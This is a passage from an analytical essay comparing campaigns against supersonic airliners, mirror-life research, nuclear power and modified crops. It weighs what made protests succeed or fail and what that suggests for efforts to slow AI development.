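Bell (1974), in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, sent questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress, with particular attention to those who had switched sides. Bell concluded from their replies and press reports that neither the economic nor the environmental objections could have defeated the plane on their own. This is far from conclusive, because politicians don't always know or admit why they voted as they did. Concorde supports the conclusion about the economic objections, because its economic prospects were also very poor and two governments built it anyway.

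The two objections were also connected. The FAA had based many of its market forecasts on flights over land, and the outcry over the boom made such flights politically difficult. With fewer routes, airlines had less reason to buy the plane. The campaign therefore caused some of the economic problems that seem to explain the plane's defeat.

Boeing's design troubles gave the opponents time. The company had won the competition with a design whose wings swung back in flight, but the machinery was too heavy, and Boeing dropped the design in 1968. The larger plane that followed had a design weight of 750,000 pounds, more than double Kennedy's target. If the first design had worked, test aircraft might already have been flying by 1970, and Congress would have found it harder to stop the project.

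In the Senate, William Proxmire of Wisconsin had opposed the plane from the start and had always lost. His persistence did little by itself, but his committee gave critics a place to testify when the public began to listen. In May 1970 Russell Train, who chaired the president's own Council on Environmental Quality, warned the committee that a fleet of 500 supersonic planes might damage the ozone layer and alter the climate. Garwin told Congress that one SST would make as much noise at an airport as fifty jumbo jets taking off together.

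This testimony carried extra weight because both men had advised the government and were now contradicting it in public. Other insiders kept quiet or changed their position. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, privately opposed subsidising the plane in 1969 but supported it a year later, telling a congressman, "I am a soldier."

The environmental movement also grew quickly in these years and turned a dispute over one aircraft into a national issue. An aide to Magnuson later said that the senator and his allies had called everyone they thought they could influence, but that trading votes doesn't work on an issue that has the whole country's attention. Research on lobbying likewise suggests that broad support matters more on issues that get more public attention.

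There is a good case that the League was necessary. Shurcliff found no organised opposition when he began, and for some time no other group was distributing this kind of material. The League also provided most of the money for the fight against the American plane. By 1970 larger environmental groups would probably have opposed the SST anyway, but they would have started with less research and money, and the public would have heard much less about the boom.

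The League was clearly not sufficient on its own. The final Senate vote would have gone the other way if three senators had changed sides, and in a contest that close, several causes may each have been necessary. Primack and von Hippel give Shurcliff the most credit for making supersonic flights over the United States impossible. They wanted scientists to take part in public disputes, so they may have judged his role generously.

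### One budget line against a treaty

The campaigners had an unusually convenient target because the federal government was paying for most of the plane's development, and Congress had to keep approving the money. Once Congress refused, the project ended, because neither Boeing nor the airlines were willing to cover the cost themselves. Stopping this one aircraft required no separate enforcement, so nobody had to write a safety standard, inspect a factory or persuade another country to sign an agreement.

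The Anti-Concorde Project in Britain, led by the campaigner Richard Wiggs, made much the same case, and Shurcliff's League in the United States supplied about a third of its money. But its task was much harder because Britain and France had committed themselves to Concorde by a treaty that gave neither side a right to withdraw. When a Labour government took office in 1964, its ministers wanted to cancel the plane, but they continued with it after their lawyers warned that France could sue for heavy damages.

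Wiggs therefore had to move two governments, and whichever withdrew first could expect to pay for it. A British government also usually controls its majority in the House of Commons, so a revolt over one item of spending was less likely. Britain and the United States differed in many other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. Even so, campaigners in both countries used similar arguments and tactics against aircraft with similar economic weaknesses, and the outcomes were opposite. Who controlled the money, and on what terms, probably explains much of the difference.

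Concorde entered service in 1976 and flew until 2003. Only fourteen carried airline passengers, all for British Airways and Air France. Pan American and Trans World Airlines had dropped their options in 1973. High fuel consumption and few seats would have limited sales anyway, but restrictions on flying over land shrank the market further.

### The ban on supersonic flight over land

In 1973 the FAA prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over US land without special permission. This was a broader achievement than the vote in Congress, which cancelled Boeing's plane but did not stop other companies' planes from flying over American cities. The FAA's rule applied to every manufacturer, and it has lasted for more than fifty years.

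The ban on supersonic flight over land may soon end. In June 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it by 3 December of that year, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The agency did not publish a proposal until July 2026. The proposal would let airlines fly at supersonic speed over land if the boom on the ground stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, less than a tenth of the average in the Oklahoma City test.

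A pilot can achieve this by choosing a speed and altitude at which the atmosphere bends the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground. The American company Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique with a small test aircraft in February 2025. According to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026), the House passed a bill in March 2026 that would require the FAA to allow such flights, and the bill then went to the Senate. The FAA aims to complete its own rules by mid-2027.

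If the limit works in practice, which depends heavily on measurement, people on the ground would keep most of the protection that Shurcliff wanted. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) explains that operators would propose their own methods of showing compliance, subject to the FAA's approval. The proposal leaves noise at airports to later rules. In the summer of 2026, environmental groups and noise campaigners were preparing to oppose it. Shurcliff could point to broken windows, but they have to argue about atmospheric models and safety margins, which are harder to explain to the public.

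### The warning about mirror life

The SST already had a contractor, a budget and the support of powerful senators when Shurcliff started campaigning against it. The campaign against mirror life began at an earlier stage, when nobody knew how to make a mirror organism.

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from "left-handed" parts and its DNA from "right-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Ordinary bacteria could not evolve into one, and scientists think the ability to make one is at least a decade away. Individual mirror molecules already exist and may be useful as drugs, partly because the body breaks them down slowly. They don't pose the same danger because they cannot reproduce.

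Living things recognise one another's molecules largely by shape. Immune systems might therefore fail to respond properly to a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and other natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail to control it. The bacterium could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment. These risks are inferred from existing biology. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* points out that the main technical report on the subject uses the words "may" and "possible" hundreds of times.

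Scientists had warned of the danger before, without much effect. In *Opening remarks* to an American workshop, Smith (2025) cites a 1992 letter in the journal *Science* and a 2010 magazine article. The US National Science Foundation nevertheless awarded a $3 million grant in 2019 for work towards synthetic mirror cells. Public funders in the European Union and China had also supported mirror life projects, according to BBC Science Focus.

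The next warning came from a much larger group, which included people who had been trying to create mirror life. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. The group included two Nobel laureates, and most of its members had started out sceptical that the risk was serious. Kate Adamala, the first author, had been one of the four lead researchers on the 2019 grant.

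The scientists who warned about mirror organisms recommended that nobody create them unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders to refuse to support such work and governments to consider laws against it. They considered laboratory safeguards insufficient because accidents happen and someone else could remove safety features from a design. They also made clear that they did not want to restrict other work, such as research on individual mirror molecules and most research on synthetic cells, so very few scientists had anything to lose.

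### The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and its allies

A small non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, has organised much of the work since then. It has helped arrange and pay for meetings on the risks and possible rules, including conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025 and in Singapore in September 2026. The Fund also acts as secretariat for an international group that is drafting policy recommendations. Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* lists four co-chairs for the group, including a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, the president of the European Research Council and the head of a research institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

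The Fund has one demand and a wide range of partners, the combination that did best in the reanalysis of Gamson's protest groups. But if a large share of the discussion takes place at meetings that one campaign arranges or pays for, officials may hear less from people who think the danger is exaggerated, a weakness that Dodyk's model of lobbying would predict. The National Academies name the Fund as the sponsor of their workshop on mirror biology, and many of the leading experts on the subject signed the original warning. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety provided a useful check in 2025, when it examined the analysis independently and supported its main findings.

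Scientists broadly agree that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying so after a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025. Two scientists who co-wrote the *Science* article later wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror life had stopped. No public evidence contradicts this, though nobody can rule out secret research.

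Scientists have not agreed on how far research should be allowed to go short of creating a complete mirror organism. Some want to ban making a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* called the Singapore meeting the leading near-term chance to build consensus for that ban. At a debate in Geneva in 2026, Gérard Escher of the science diplomacy foundation GESDA argued for a few clear, narrow limits rather than a global framework that tries to anticipate every danger.

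Funders moved more slowly than researchers. In October 2025, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman were still urging as many public and private funders as possible to commit themselves, above all the largest, because a researcher turned down by one funder can look for another (*Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*).

The largest step came in July 2026, when the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms, at home or abroad. Universities that receive federal money for the life sciences must also report some dangerous research that they fund from other sources. The policy does not prohibit privately funded work, and prohibiting it would need a new law. The policy does not restrict purely computational research in most cases, and it gave departments 180 days to write detailed guidance.

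The campaign can take only part of the credit for this policy. It mentions mirror organisms in a footnote to much wider restrictions on experiments that make germs more dangerous. Those restrictions followed a 2025 executive order by Trump and arose from fears of laboratory accidents, which had grown since the Covid-19 pandemic. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window opened for another reason, when mirror life was already on a list of known dangers. The warning in *Science* very probably put it on that list, although no public document links the footnote to the authors or the Fund.

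Elsewhere, governments and international bodies have mostly offered statements and plans:

- In February 2026 the World Health Organization published *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), which found few foreseeable benefits and a plausible risk of catastrophe.
- The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for clear limits and a dedicated global forum, as United Nations University reports.
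- The British government committed itself to work towards identifying and reducing the risks. The Fund reported this in GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter in which biosecurity groups describe their own activities.
- An American and a Chinese non-governmental organisation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, jointly called for national and international rules.

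The Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reported in September 2026 that no government had yet banned mirror life research by law and that scientists disagreed about a ban (*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*). So by late 2026 the campaign had changed researchers' aims and what the American government would fund, but a private company in most countries could still legally try to build a mirror bacterium.

It is also too early to credit the campaign with preventing anything, because nobody could have made mirror life by 2026 even without a warning. At most, some scientists gave up a goal that they would probably have kept pursuing if nobody had done the analysis. The scientists who did the analysis came before the public campaign and supplied its expertise, so they seem more indispensable than the organisation that now supports them.

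### What is easier before anyone depends on the technology

Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* lists five conditions that made the halt in mirror life research hold:

1. the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm
2. no commercial investment had gone into the dangerous capability
3. the researchers were few enough to coordinate
4. no state had staked its competitive position on being first
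5. the pioneers were willing to give up their own work

The article suggests that research might have continued if any of the five had been missing. The SST gives reason to doubt that all five are always necessary. Its developers included one of the world's largest aircraft companies, the government saw it as a contest with Britain, France and the Soviet Union, and its leading supporters never changed their minds. The campaigners still won because the project depended on public money that Congress could withhold.

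Mirror life research also depended on funding from public research agencies, so they could stop it by declining to pay. When companies can finance a technology from profits or investors, campaigners have no single budget to target, which is one difficulty for the proposed ban on superintelligence.

Acting early also reduces the number of people who will fight back. In 1967 The Harvard Crimson observed that the more money and labour went into the SST, the harder it would be to answer no to basic questions about it. By 1971 thousands of jobs depended on the plane in an industry that was already struggling. Nobody loses a job if mirror bacteria never exist, and no customer has to switch to a substitute. Their main expected use is to make mirror molecules, which chemists can already make in other ways. Cuéllar and colleagues draw a similar contrast with nuclear weapons, which states already had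 and valued when serious negotiations over them began.

The disadvantage of acting early is that the evidence is weaker. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can't foresee a technology's harms well while it is new and easy to change, and that by the time the harms are obvious, changing it has become slow and expensive. Shurcliff could cite a city that had lived under sonic booms for five months. The campaign against mirror life has no victims to interview or accident to investigate, and it cannot responsibly create the organism to test its fears, so it depends on officials trusting experts about something that has never happened.

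An early victory also has to last. Cuéllar and colleagues mention that investing $500 million to $1 billion might produce mirror bacteria sooner than the usual estimate of ten years or more. Some governments and companies could afford that now, and the price may fall as other parts of biology advance. At the end of 2025 the Fund warned that research with different aims might make mirror life easier to create.

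The lack of an industry may also be temporary. If mirror molecules become successful medicines, drug companies will want cheaper ways to produce them, and some of those methods may use the components that campaigners hope to ban. A limit on those components would be easier to agree on before companies build factories that need them.

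## Why did protests against nuclear power and modified crops win in some countries and lose in others?

Campaigners against supersonic airliners fought only two big national contests, in the United States and Britain, while campaigners against nuclear power fought more than a dozen. In the 1970s, protesters in most rich democracies asked their governments to stop building reactors, for much the same reasons and with similar marches, leaflets and lawsuits. Denmark never built a nuclear power station, while France built more than fifty reactors. In the late 1990s, campaigners against genetically modified crops won in Europe and lost in the United States. Because the demands and methods were so similar, political conditions probably explain much of the difference in results.

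### How open and how strong each state was

*Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) compares the antinuclear movements of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. It looks at two parts of each country's political opportunity structure, the institutions and alliances that make it easier or harder for outsiders to influence the government.

A state's openness depended on how many parties competed for votes, how independent the legislature was of the executive, and how easily new groups could reach officials. Its ability to carry out decisions depended on how centralised it was, how much it controlled the companies involved, and how much courts could interfere.

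| Country | Open to new demands? | Able to carry out decisions? | Protesters' main methods | Result by the mid-1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Elections, lobbying, a referendum | A limit of twelve reactors and a promise to close them by 2010 |
| United States | Yes | No | Hearings, lawsuits, state ballots | Stricter safety rules, long delays and many cancelled orders |
| France | No | Yes | Mass demonstrations, site occupations | A programme that went ahead almost unchanged |
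| West Germany | No | No | Site occupations, demonstrations, lawsuits | Delay, stalemate and a new Green party |

Protesters mostly used ordinary politics when officials would listen to them, and were more likely to confront the police when officials would not. A weak state helped protesters even when officials refused to listen. A reactor takes years to build with borrowed money, so a court order or a new safety rule can make it unprofitable without anyone in government deciding to abandon nuclear power.

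Kitschelt had only one country for each combination of openness and capacity, so any other difference between the four countries could also explain the results. Sweden is also a doubtful success for the protesters, because it finished all twelve reactors and was getting roughly half its electricity from them by the late 1980s.

### Eighteen countries instead of four

Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, extended the comparison to eighteen industrial democracies. Kolb measured success up to the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 by the share of planned reactors that each country never built, or shut down for reasons that were not purely technical or economic. This is a better measure than how much of a country's electricity came from reactors. Switzerland got 37% of its electricity from reactors and Canada only 12%, but the Swiss movement had stopped a far larger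 share of its country's planned reactors.

Across the eighteen countries, the movement did better where politicians disagreed about nuclear power and where more of the public opposed it. Disagreement among politicians was most closely linked to success. Neither the strength of the movement nor a country's dependence on imported energy had a statistically significant link to success.

Movements also did much better if they started before their country had any reactors. Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway all gave up their plans to build them. Protesters there acted before anyone had much money at stake, as the campaigners against mirror life did, and Kolb attributes the protesters' success to this timing. But these four countries were also small, with divided politicians and publics hostile to nuclear power, so it's hard to tell how much early action contributed.

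Denmark is the most relevant of the four to this question because its campaign centred on a single-issue organisation. The Organisation for Information about Atomic Power (OOA, from its Danish initials) was a national umbrella group for local antinuclear groups. In 1973, an electricity company announced plans for a reactor. OOA asked parliament for a public debate before any decision, which was easier to grant than a ban. Only two small left-wing parties supported the request at first, but parliament later agreed to wait and paid for an information campaign. In August 1976 the prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, learned from opinion polls how unpopular nuclear power was and shelved the plans. Parliament formally ruled out nuclear power in the mid-1980s.

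OOA probably deserves a good deal of credit for the delay, which gave opposition time to grow. It also had a weak opponent, since Denmark had no reactors to close, no large reactor industry and a government reluctant to force the issue.

Stronger movements did not win more. Very strong movements in France, West Germany, Switzerland and the United States won little or gained only moderate concessions, while movements of moderate strength in Denmark and Norway got everything they wanted. One reason is that governments that give way early never face huge demonstrations. A strong movement is partly a sign that the government has refused to listen, so Kolb's figures may understate how much strength helps.

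Kolb and Kitschelt also disagree about which states were open. Kolb counts West Germany among the most open and Sweden as fairly closed, the reverse of Kitschelt's view. Kolb's index gives points for federal government and powerful courts, which Kitschelt treats as signs of weak capacity. Despite the different labels, they mostly agree that divided power helps protesters by giving them more places to cause delay. In Kolb's data, divided power helped only in the fourteen countries that went ahead with nuclear power. Where nobody had built anything, protesters had little to obstruct and needed to persuade politicians.

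This is a small set of countries, and one researcher scored most of the conditions. Some nuclear plans would also have been dropped without protest, because demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis than planners had expected. Kolb writes in *Protest and Opportunities* that two decades of research after Kitschelt had established only that some political opportunities matter some of the time.

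### Why lawsuits and occupations worked in Germany and not in France

Kolb traces the difference between Germany and France partly to the law. Under German law, a nuclear plant needed every precaution that science and technology allowed. This wording was vague enough to let judges rule on safety, and in 1977 courts suspended construction at four sites. France had no atomic energy law that set out safety principles, so opponents could argue only about procedure. They sued over more than fourteen planned plants between 1975 and 1981 and almost always lost.

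The German lawsuits permanently stopped only one plant, Mülheim-Kärlich, but they made many others slower and more expensive to build. A 1981 estimate put the cost of nuclear electricity in Germany at 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, compared with 6.1 if there had been no delays or new safety requirements. As with the supersonic airliner, campaigners may therefore have caused some of the costs that seem to have defeated nuclear power.

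Mass protest also had different results in different countries. In early 1975 a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-western Germany. The police removed them, but several thousand came back, and the occupation lasted most of the year. Violent clashes at another site, Brokdorf, in late 1976 made nuclear power a national political issue and split the two governing parties. Germany issued no licences to build new nuclear plants between July 1977 and July 1982.

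In France, 40,000 to 60,000 people demonstrated in July 1977 against a reactor at Creys-Malville. The demonstration turned into a battle with the police, and the movement never fully recovered. The main French parties argued about who should own the nuclear industry and profit from it, but hardly questioned whether France should have one.

Germany's voting system also later helped the movement, because it let the Greens enter parliament in 1983 with little more than 5% of the national vote. By 1998 they were in government. French elections make it much harder for a small party to win seats. But when the French Greens joined a coalition in 1997, the new government closed the reactor at Creys-Malville, twenty years after the demonstration had failed to stop it.

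### One disaster and four different reactions

The Chernobyl accident frightened people across Europe at the same time, so it can help test whether a disaster is enough to revive a movement. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak counted protests in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, using reports from one national newspaper in each country.

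The number of protests rose sharply only in Germany. Switzerland had a few large demonstrations, France had slightly more protests but no real increase in participants, and the Netherlands had no increase at all. Radiation levels cannot easily explain these differences, because they varied greatly from place to place and nobody could measure them reliably in the first weeks. In Kehl, on the German bank of the Rhine, the authorities told children not to play on the grass, while French authorities across the bridge in Strasbourg said that lettuces like those in Kehl were harmless.

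Koopmans and Duyvendak point to what was already happening in each country. Less than a month before the Chernobyl accident, 80,000 Germans had demonstrated against a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, and the main opposition party also opposed it, so German campaigners already had an organisation, allies and a site for protests. The Dutch government was about to decide where to put two new reactors, but with an election coming it quickly postponed the decision, before the movement had done anything. This left protesters with little to demand, and only a few dozen people came to their rallies. Chernobyl opened what Kingdon would call a policy window in all four countries, but only the German movement was in a good position to use it.

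### Which combinations went with policy change

Marco Giugni, whose reviews of research on social movements appear earlier, argued that protest could change policy directly, indirectly by first changing public opinion or winning over politicians, or jointly, when it coincides with powerful allies, favourable opinion or both. In a 2004 study of ecology, antinuclear and peace movements in Italy, Switzerland and the United States, Giugni found most support for the joint effect. Ecology movements had the most influence and peace movements had almost none, which Giugni attributed to how closely each issue touched the core interests of the state.

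Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, retested the finding using qualitative comparative analysis. Researchers use this method to find combinations of conditions that lead to a result, allowing for the possibility that several combinations lead to the same one. Ordinary statistics instead estimate how much each factor adds on average.

Giugni and Yamasaki chose 30 periods between 1975 and 1995 when one of the movements was unusually active or unusually quiet. For each period, they recorded whether protest was strong, whether public opinion was favourable and whether the movement had strong allies in parliament. They then checked whether policy had changed two years later, or five years later for nuclear power. If two periods ended in change and differed in only one condition, they dropped that condition because it could not have been necessary.

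Environmental policy, for example, changed after strong protest in Italy, Switzerland and the United States. Allies were weak in all three countries, but public opinion was favourable in Italy and less favourable in the other two. Policy changed in either case, so the explanation doesn't need opinion, only the combination of strong protest and weak allies.

The results for the other two movements were more complicated:

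- **Nuclear power** had two routes to change. In Italy, strong protest and a hostile public were enough after Chernobyl, even though the movement had few allies in parliament beforehand. A referendum in 1987 led to a moratorium. In Switzerland, protest had faded by the late 1980s, but a hostile public and allies in parliament preceded a referendum in 1990 that halted new plants for ten years.
- **Military policy** had three routes. One combined protest, allies and favourable opinion. The other two involved little protest, with either favourable opinion or allies present but not both.

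Giugni and Yamasaki conclude that protest was never enough by itself, but their data support this less clearly than they suggest. They coded five periods as having strong protest without favourable public opinion or strong allies, and policy change followed in two of them. Both concerned the environment, and in both more than half the public wanted higher environmental spending, but fewer than the 63% the researchers required to count opinion as favourable. In the other three periods, which concerned nuclear and military policy, protest failed.

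Strong protest, favourable public opinion and strong allies did not guarantee a change in policy, even together. Policy changed after only one of the three periods that combined them. Antinuclear movements in Switzerland and the United States had all these conditions in the late 1970s but won no change within five years.

When they compared countries, Giugni and Yamasaki reported that change in Italy required protest, strong allies and favourable public opinion together. But this depends on counting the Italian antinuclear movement of 1986 as having strong allies, although its score of 94.5 was well below their cut-off of 121. Coding that case consistently leaves the two Italian successes with protest and favourable opinion in common, but not strong allies. The measure of allies was also crude, because it used the seats of left-leaning parties, adjusted for the number of parties, regardless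 of their views on reactors.

Protest usually seems to need help, especially on subjects that governments consider vital, and the kind of help varies. Kolb found more support for indirect effects, where protest helps to create allies and a sympathetic public, than for joint effects, where protest works only alongside them. If the effects are joint, a small organisation may have to wait for these conditions to appear instead of helping to create them. Kolb had no data over time to show that protest had changed opinion, so it remains unclear which account is right.

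### Modified crops in Europe and America

American farmers began growing modified soya and maize on a large scale in 1996. The first varieties resisted insects or tolerated weedkiller. These traits helped farmers but gave shoppers almost no benefit, so Europeans lost very little by refusing to eat them.

European groups had criticised genetic modification since the 1980s, but hardly anyone listened. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. Shipments of modified soya reached European ports the same year, and in February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Together, BSE and Dolly made people much less willing to trust officials and scientists about food, though neither involved modified crops.

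Greenpeace activists blocked ships, and others tore up field trials of modified crops, often at night. Friends of the Earth put pressure on supermarkets, and consumer groups, churches and small farmers joined the campaign. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. The British supermarket chain Iceland removed modified ingredients from its own products in 1998, and most of its large competitors followed within about a year. Monsanto, the American company that led the industry, spent $5 million on a European advertising campaign, which failed to stop the trend.

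The European Union's rules also helped the campaigners. A new modified crop needed the support of enough member states, and national governments could temporarily ban an approved crop if they had new evidence of a risk. Austria and Luxembourg did so in 1997. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the rules became stricter. Approvals then stopped, although no law had suspended them, in what is called a de facto moratorium. Green parties were in government in several countries, including France and Germany, so the campaigners had allies who could vote on approvals.

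The American campaign had far fewer ways to block modified crops. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration decided to treat most modified foods like any others, and no state could block a federal approval for the whole country. American shoppers also trusted their regulators more than Europeans did and had experienced nothing like BSE. In 2000 a coalition that included Friends of the Earth found StarLink, a modified maize approved only for animals, in taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products, but the government kept approving other modified crops.

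Campaigners against modified crops won in America when they had a few large buyers to persuade. Monsanto gave up its modified potatoes in 2001 after McDonald's and other big customers turned against them. In 2004 it shelved a modified wheat, largely because American and Canadian farmers feared losing sales to Europe and Japan. Maize and soya were much harder targets because most of the crop feeds animals or becomes oil and syrup, so few shoppers see it.

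The United States, Canada and Argentina complained about the moratorium to the World Trade Organization in 2003. The EU approved a modified maize for import in 2004, after introducing stricter rules on labelling and tracing. In 2006 the WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment, but it did not rule on whether the crops were safe. The ruling hardly changed what European farmers grew. In 2018 they planted about 0.1 million hectares of modified crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

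No single organisation produced this result. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth led much of the campaign, but both work on many issues, and they depended on farmers, retailers, ministers and two food stories they had not created.

### Harrison's estimates of what protest contributed

Few people have tried to put numbers on how much such protests contributed. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, did so in order to learn whether protesters could slow the development of AI. Harrison looked for technologies with similar commercial or strategic support, whose opponents feared similar dangers, and then estimated how much protest had raised the chance of each decision:

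| Decision | Increase in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| More ambitious British climate policies in 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| Cancelling SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight | 30 to 60 |
| Europe's moratorium on modified crops | 30 to 50 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out from 2011 | 10 to 30 |
| Cancelling SPICE, a British experiment on reflecting sunlight | 10 to 30 |

Harrison gave lower figures for most of the decisions on nuclear weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals.

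The SCoPEx and SPICE experiments would have tested equipment for spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. Harvard put SCoPEx on hold in 2021, weeks after Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, objected to a test flight in northern Sweden. Protest is less clearly the reason SPICE was cancelled, because its lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent.

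These numbers are informed guesses. Harrison spent only about two to four hours on each case and warned that important factors might be missing. Harrison had also taken part in AI protests. A commenter, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out that the original calculation exaggerated the protests' effect by treating each decision as certain once protests had happened. Harrison then revised the definition.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Harrison looked for cases where people had restrained a technology and protest might have contributed. These cases can show that protest sometimes works, but not how often. Harrison also left out the American supersonic airliner, reasoning that technical problems and rising costs may have mattered more than protest, although the votes in Congress were close.

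Harrison studied the crop protests separately and in much more depth, reading for 70 to 80 hours and surveying six historians. This work supports three points about AI. A small protest can get wide coverage if it is well timed, and an event can alarm the public about a technology without being a disaster or even involving that technology. But the crop campaigners had sympathetic parties in government, while protesters who wanted to pause AI had none in 2023.

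Boycotts also look less promising against AI. Developers were losing money on their models and investing for the long term, so a fall in sales would have worried them less than it worried a supermarket. Another commenter, Mikhail Samin, objected that none of the industries on the list could have spent tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. Harrison replied that spending on AI lobbying was probably no higher than biotechnology companies had once spent. That comparison is out of date, because it was made when investors valued OpenAI at about $30 billion.

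### Did winning make people safer?

After the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors almost at once and set closing dates for the rest. Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' operating lives only months earlier, but it now faced huge demonstrations and a state election that the Greens went on to win. The last three reactors closed in April 2023.

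The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant records to estimate which plants would have produced less if the German reactors that closed after Fukushima had kept running. Coal-fired plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 version of their study, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the total cost was $12 billion a year. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. They concluded that the benefits of avoiding accident risk and saving on waste were much smaller than this. The German government also agreed in 2021 to pay the electricity companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

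Renewable electricity in Germany has grown by more than the reactors used to produce, and the country burned about half as much coal for electricity in 2023 as in 2010. Supporters of the phase-out cite both facts in reply to the economists, but the economists were asking how much less coal Germany would have burned if it had kept the reactors while adding renewables.

A better reply is that the two policies were politically linked. The coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that first agreed to phase out nuclear power also passed the 2000 law guaranteeing high prices for wind and solar electricity. German demand then helped make solar panels cheap worldwide. If the antinuclear movement was necessary for that law, its benefits could outweigh all the harms. But a government could have supported solar power and kept its reactors, so this is a better defence of the movement than of closing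 reactors before coal plants.

Supporters of the protests also say that no estimate can properly count a rare disaster or waste that stays dangerous for many thousands of years. They are right that these risks are uncertain, but coal has killed hundreds of times more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima. Accidents would have to be a far greater risk than experience suggests for nuclear power to be as deadly. The same objection applies to the early victories. Denmark, for example, avoided reactors but still got about nine-tenths of its electricity from coal in 1990.

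The evidence that modified crops are dangerous to eat has always been weak. The European Commission reviewed 25 years of research it had funded and concluded in 2010 that these crops were not in themselves riskier than conventional ones. The US National Academies of Sciences reached a similar conclusion about health in 2016.

Critics of Europe's restrictions say they also did harm. The economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that modified crops had, on average, reduced pesticide use by 37% and raised yields by 22%, with larger gains in poor countries. In 2022 Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim estimated that growing modified crops as widely in Europe as in America would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes a year, or about 7.5% of the total from EU farming. Most of the cut would come from farming less land elsewhere. Critics add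 that fear of losing European customers discouraged African governments from approving crops their farmers could have used.

Campaigners answer that safety was never their only concern, and that they also objected to a few companies owning patents on seeds and to crops that encouraged farmers to rely on one weedkiller. They were partly right about weedkillers, because resistant weeds have become a serious problem on American farms. The National Academies also found no clear sign that modified crops had made American yields grow faster than before. These are good reasons to regulate how farmers use particular crops, but weaker ones for blocking a whole method of breeding. On present evidence, the European campaign probably did little or nothing to make food safer.

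### What both victories look like in 2026

Germany still has no working nuclear power stations, and the owners of its old ones are dismantling them. Several other European countries have changed course. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, and Sweden, which once promised to close all its reactors by 2010, has agreed to lend money for new ones. Italy's government wants to bring nuclear power back, although voters rejected it in 1987 and again in 2011. Even Denmark's government has begun to study newer types of reactor. Politicians have reopened the subject largely because of concern about the climate and Russian gas, which the campaigners of the 1970s could hardly have foreseen.

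The EU still allows farmers to grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize grown mainly in Spain, and many member countries forbid even that. But the EU imports large amounts of modified soya for animal feed. In the United States, more than 90% of the maize, soya and cotton comes from modified varieties, and since 2022 companies have had to disclose modified ingredients in many foods.

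Europe is loosening its rules on modified crops in response to gene editing, which can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to treat many edited plants much like conventional ones, while keeping the strict rules for crops with foreign genes and for edited crops that tolerate weedkillers. England, no longer bound by EU law, opened a simpler route to market for edited plants in November 2025.

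## Who brought about the landmine ban, and did the method work on other weapons?

Campaigners against nuclear reactors and genetically modified crops could win in one country while losing in the next. Weapons are harder to ban one country at a time, because armies are reluctant to give up a weapon while their neighbours keep it. Even so, 122 countries signed a treaty in December 1997 banning antipersonnel landmines, five years after six organisations began campaigning for one. Several later campaigns have used the same method against other weapons.

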